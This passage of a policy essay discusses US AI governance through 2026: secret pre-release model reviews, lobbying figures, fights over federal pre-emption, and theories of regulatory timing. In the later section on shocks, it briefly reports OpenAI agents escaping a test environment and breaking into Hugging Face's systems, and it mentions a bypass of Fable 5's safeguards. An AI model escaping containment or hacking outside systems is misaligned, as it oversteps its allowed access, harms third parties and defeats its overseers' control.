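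Critics from several political camps say the United States now licenses models without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had operated an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the news outlet Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion about the August framework.

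De Mooy gives the most useful version of this criticism because she accepts the government's main premise, that it is reasonable to review models with advanced cyber abilities before release. Her objection is that developers and the public cannot find out:

- which abilities make a model subject to review;
- when the 30 days start, and what happens when they end;
- how officials choose the organisations that get early access, of which there were roughly 100 in August;
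- how a developer can appeal;
- what the government will disclose afterwards.

The case for secrecy is strongest on the first point, since a published test could show attackers which abilities worry the government. De Mooy answers that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption strength, while agencies kept their assessment methods classified. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the other four, since an enemy would gain little from knowing, for example, how to file an appeal. She also proposes that a model be free for release when the review period ends, unless the government names a law that lets it continue the restriction.

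Secrecy may also weaken the review itself. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that most of the companies that have read it are large. A smaller developer could learn late in planning a release that officials expect a month's access to its model, while OpenAI has already been through the process twice.

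The charge that the process is unaccountable is well supported, but the charge that it is a licence fits some cases better than others. OpenAI waited for approval before releasing GPT-5.6, as a company would if it needed a licence. Astra is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had its own reasons to wait. OpenAI did not refuse in either case, so it is unknown what the government would have done if it had. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. That protection only helps a company willing to sue, and Anthropic preferred to negotiate while a directive was in force against its best models.

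Some members of Congress instead wanted to give federal authorities explicit power to halt AI models through the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Reuters described in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Such a law could be harsher than anything in the August framework, but companies would at least know who could stop a model and on what grounds.

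### What the attention of 2023 contributed

Executive Order 14110, the main American legal result of the attention to AI in 2023, was revoked more than sixteen months before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5. But the Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced during the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Many other leading developers have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

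In the Fable 5 case, CAISI tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards. Without experienced testers or a working relationship with the company, the government would have found it harder to lift the controls with confidence. CAISI, created in 2023, therefore more likely shortened the shutdown than caused it, although Anthropic is the only source for what the testers concluded.

As far as the published accounts show, the testing bodies started none of these interventions. The Fable 5 directive followed a report from Amazon. The executive order let the NSA decide which models to cover, although OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do the testing, as SiliconANGLE reported. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, De Mooy writes. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Astra too, and the system card includes its work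 on the model's behaviour and on how well people can monitor the model. The institute has no power to hold back a release.

The timing suggests that new cyber abilities mattered more than early government attention. American officials had been able to test models before release since 2024, yet there is no public record of them holding one back until June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If attention or testing capacity had been enough to prompt intervention, officials would probably have held back an earlier model. People familiar with the GPT-5.6 request also attributed it to the model's abilities.

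Congress passed the current export control statute in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and the idea of controlling what foreigners may learn from American technology is decades older. Officials had no law written for AI models, so they used one written for something else, as officials had done with Facebook's Libra currency.

The events of 2023 may still have had some hard-to-trace influence. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, and by 2026 companies and officials were used to the idea that the government might examine a model before release. But an administration worried about hacking could have sought early access without that history. Altman, who had proposed licences to the Senate in May 2023, told Axios in September 2026 that he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his testimony.

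## Competing explanations of why early attention did or did not bind

Congress never set up the framework that Altman expected, although senators from both parties had wanted a federal AI agency in 2023. Commentators disagree about why early attention produced so little law in the United States and more elsewhere. Many of their arguments draw on two older theories about technology and regulation.

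### Two theories of bad timing

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology early on, when they cannot foresee its harmful consequences, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Now the harm is obvious, but too much else depends on cars for people to change them easily.

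A simpler explanation is the "pacing problem", which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, he says this leaves some problems governed by outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight. A faster legislature would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because legislators still would not know what to prohibit.

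Collingridge's theory fits platforms fairly well. It predicts that early lawmakers would miss important harms and that later lawmakers would struggle to correct them. When a House subcommittee questioned Facebook in June 2006, the company had not yet introduced its news feed, so nobody could ask how the feed ranked posts. The pacing problem predicts the long wait for statutes and the reliance on a 1996 law in the meantime.

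For AI, Collingridge's theory predicts badly aimed early rules, followed by growing resistance from the industry. The first prediction held for the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which sorted AI by its use and fit general-purpose models badly. But governments at Bletchley Park named cybersecurity as a danger in 2023, and hacking ability led American officials to intervene in 2026. Governments may have foreseen this danger because, as Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a new technology can cause harm through a mechanism that people already understand. He also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, which describes general-purpose models well.

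The pacing problem predicts that AI statutes will come late and that officials will fall back on older laws, as they did with privacy and export law. Neither theory explains why China, the EU and the United States responded so differently to the same models, so an explanation of those differences has to include politics.

### The lesson of social media

One explanation, which Senator Blumenthal gave, is that lawmakers regretted acting slowly on social media and so acted sooner on AI. Carlton and Neikrie (2023) argued this more fully in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*, published nine days after Altman's testimony. They worked for groups campaigning for social media reform and saw a "narrow window" before generative AI became too entangled with society to hold accountable. They wanted Congress to regulate how companies design products, let outside researchers examine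 them, and change the incentives in the business model.

Governments legislated much faster on frontier AI than on platforms, which supports part of this explanation. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, also applied the lesson from platforms directly in 2023, when they proposed a bill to deny generative AI the protection of Section 230.

Regret over social media explains the early AI hearings better than it explains what followed them. It fits Congress poorly, because lawmakers there talked a lot about the lesson but passed little law. Senators repeatedly compared AI with social media in 2023, but in March 2026 a witness was still asking them to clarify that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. The explanation fits the state legislatures better, since California's and New York's both voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases before their governors intervened. Carlton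 and Neikrie had warned that public support for regulating social media often failed to become policy.

### Hearings and promises in place of laws

A less flattering explanation is that hearings, summits and voluntary commitments reduced the pressure to legislate while companies lobbied against new laws. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) argue that a surge of lobbyists "effectively throttled" federal regulation. They searched federal disclosures for lobbying on AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres.

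| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 |

The count includes lobbyists for whom AI was a small part of the job, and many clients were hospitals, banks or manufacturers with no interest in release dates. But companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings in 2025.

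Spending on AI lobbying also rose. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Anthropic, newly registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). All three amounts were company records, although Nvidia uses a different accounting method. They are still modest by the platforms' standards. Meta, for example, spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023.

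After the Fable 5 directive, rules on releasing models became a main subject of this lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the same article, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said companies were trying to deter regulation as much as to win government support. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that spending does not show that any decision changed, and that disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

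Donors funded both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent more on the midterms, with over $63 million compared to at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a primary, while Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047.

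Opponents of regulation also argue that it would help China. Leading the Future said the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership" (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But the Chinese government has screened chatbots since 2023, so developers there can't release them freely either, which weakens the argument.

### Attempts to override state law

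The industry's most specific goal was federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It dominated AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Supporters made several attempts:

- *July 2025.* The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.
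- *December 2025.* President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.
- *March 2026.* The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development while leaving them general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Republicans had by then failed twice to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills, and hoped to add it to a package on children's online safety, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reported.
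- *July 2026.* The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which conflicting state AI laws would give way to federal rules. Later that month the FRONTIER Act proposed to bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
- *November 2026.* Representative Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act let stronger state laws survive.

None of this had become a statute by the end of November. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) credits Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, with a large role in defeating the 2025 moratorium. The pressure may have achieved more outside Congress. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or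 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing does not prove the lawsuits caused the change.

The pressure for rules did not fall after 2023, as it should have if hearings and promises had relieved it. States passed more than twice as many AI-related laws in 2024 as in 2023, and in a November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Lawmakers also drew on promises when writing laws, as California did with the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant defends such non-binding measures as "the worst form of governance, except for all the others".

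The claim about lobbying is better supported, but heavy lobbying does not always succeed. France, Germany and Italy sided with their AI companies in 2023 and got only part of what they wanted. American lobbying on AI was flat until 2022 and jumped in 2023, when Congress became more interested, so some of it was probably a response to proposed laws.

### The case for waiting

Some say lawmakers were right to hold back. The R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* argues that haste has been the real problem with platform regulation. It cites a 2022 Minnesota bill that would have stopped large platforms from using algorithms to target posts at minors. The bill did not specify which algorithms, so it covered all of them, including those that show the newest posts first.

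In this view, Section 230 was a success. Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* credits it with the growth of Facebook, Google and Yelp, and calls for the same protection for chatbots. The worry now is that AI will face a patchwork of state laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that such a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. The trade group CCIA estimates that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption.

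History supports this argument. A licensing law based on the fears that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2 would have restricted a model that now looks harmless. If the EU had passed its 2021 draft of the AI Act within a year, it would have had to reopen the law almost immediately.

Section 230 complicates the case for waiting, however, because it was itself an early rule that fixed assumptions about an industry nobody yet understood. Carson (2026) told the Senate that it was a "meta-law", one that decides who will govern an industry rather than how. He argued that the first such law often becomes the last major one, because it determines who can resist corrections, and that pre-empting state AI laws without a federal framework would repeat the mistake. Carson co-founded Public First, so he is not a neutral witness, but he and R Street both object to passing laws before legislators understand what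 they are regulating.

Some evidence suggests that products can thrive without Section 230's protection and that early AI rules caused little delay, which weakens the case for waiting to regulate. ChatGPT spread rapidly without any assurance that Section 230 covered it. The Centre for the Governance of AI found no delayed public releases in the EU in early 2026, after the AI Act's duties had begun. Privacy law did delay models, so the argument that regulation delays products applies better to that older law than to the AI Act.

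Restraint can explain what governments did whether or not it was wise. It partly explains Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and it fits Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110. But Trump's administration took a model offline in June 2026, so its restraint lasted less than seventeen months.

### Old powers and new shocks

The remaining explanation is that governments bind companies when officials already have a legal power and an alarming event gives them a reason to use it. Parson supports the first part, arguing that controlling a risk takes legal authority, administrative capacity, technical competence and political support, as well as knowledge of the danger. Early concern alone does not create these.

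Several cases fit this explanation. Italy's regulator had privacy law and a data leak to act on. The Commerce Department had export law and a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The FTC had the Cambridge Analytica scandal and its earlier privacy order against Facebook. Payments law also gave regulators leverage over Libra.

The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because it created new powers and the Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed. China also wrote new rules quickly, but gave them to a regulator that already controlled online content. American officials sometimes secured compliance without clear authority. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a blog post from before the June directive, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had a legal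 basis for the refusal, but Anthropic complied.

This explanation would be weaker if a serious shock led to no order even though officials had a power they could have used. A possible case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reports that the FTC has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but no public order to withhold a model followed. The incident was more concrete than the disputed report about Fable 5. Officials must also want to act, and relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad in June.

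"Shock" is also a vague concept, because it is easy to find an alarming event before almost any government decision. A fair test would list the shocks first and then count how many led to orders.

### Whether an early law would have been better

Mowshowitz concludes from this pattern that if a government fails to prepare reasonable rules, it will improvise worse ones in a crisis. He supports a formal review of the few most capable models, but expected the administration to carry it out badly. The abrupt Fable 5 directive partly supports his view.

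Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation think tank, agrees that informal decisions can be worse than formal ones because they favour the well connected. But he thinks vetting models before release is a bad idea in any form. A colleague warned that requiring approval would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators' hands.

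An early licensing law could have been worse. A president hostile to one company could have revoked its licence through the agency Altman proposed, on a firmer legal basis than export law provided. A developer might also have waited longer for a licence than Anthropic did to restore Fable 5. Mowshowitz concedes that earlier proposals may have been premature.

Congress also had options between requiring licenses and doing nothing, such as a review with published rules or a law that expires. The transparency and audit duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, and its freeze on state laws, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

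An expiry date is close to the remedy that Collingridge proposed. Since nobody can foresee a technology's effects, he wanted decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling say that scholars cite his dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to pay for without predicting the mistakes it would correct. Even a short freeze can be too long in a fast-moving field. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported a complaint by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A rule that is easy to correct is also easy for its opponents to remove, as the revocation of Executive Order 14110 showed.

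### Explanations that fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Regret over social media may have prompted the early hearings in Congress, while lobbying and the fight over state laws helped block a federal statute. Officials then used existing powers when models became good at hacking. A governor may also sincerely believe that a bill is premature after hearing so from lobbyists. Critics of the industry and advocates of restraint disagree about whether the absence of a federal law reflects capture or good judgement, and release dates cannot settle that disagreement.

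There are too few cases to isolate one cause. The EU, for example, had a bill in progress, a strong privacy law and few leading AI developers of its own, and any of these could explain why it legislated before Congress did. California and New York are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but New York modelled its final law on California's, so the two are not independent.
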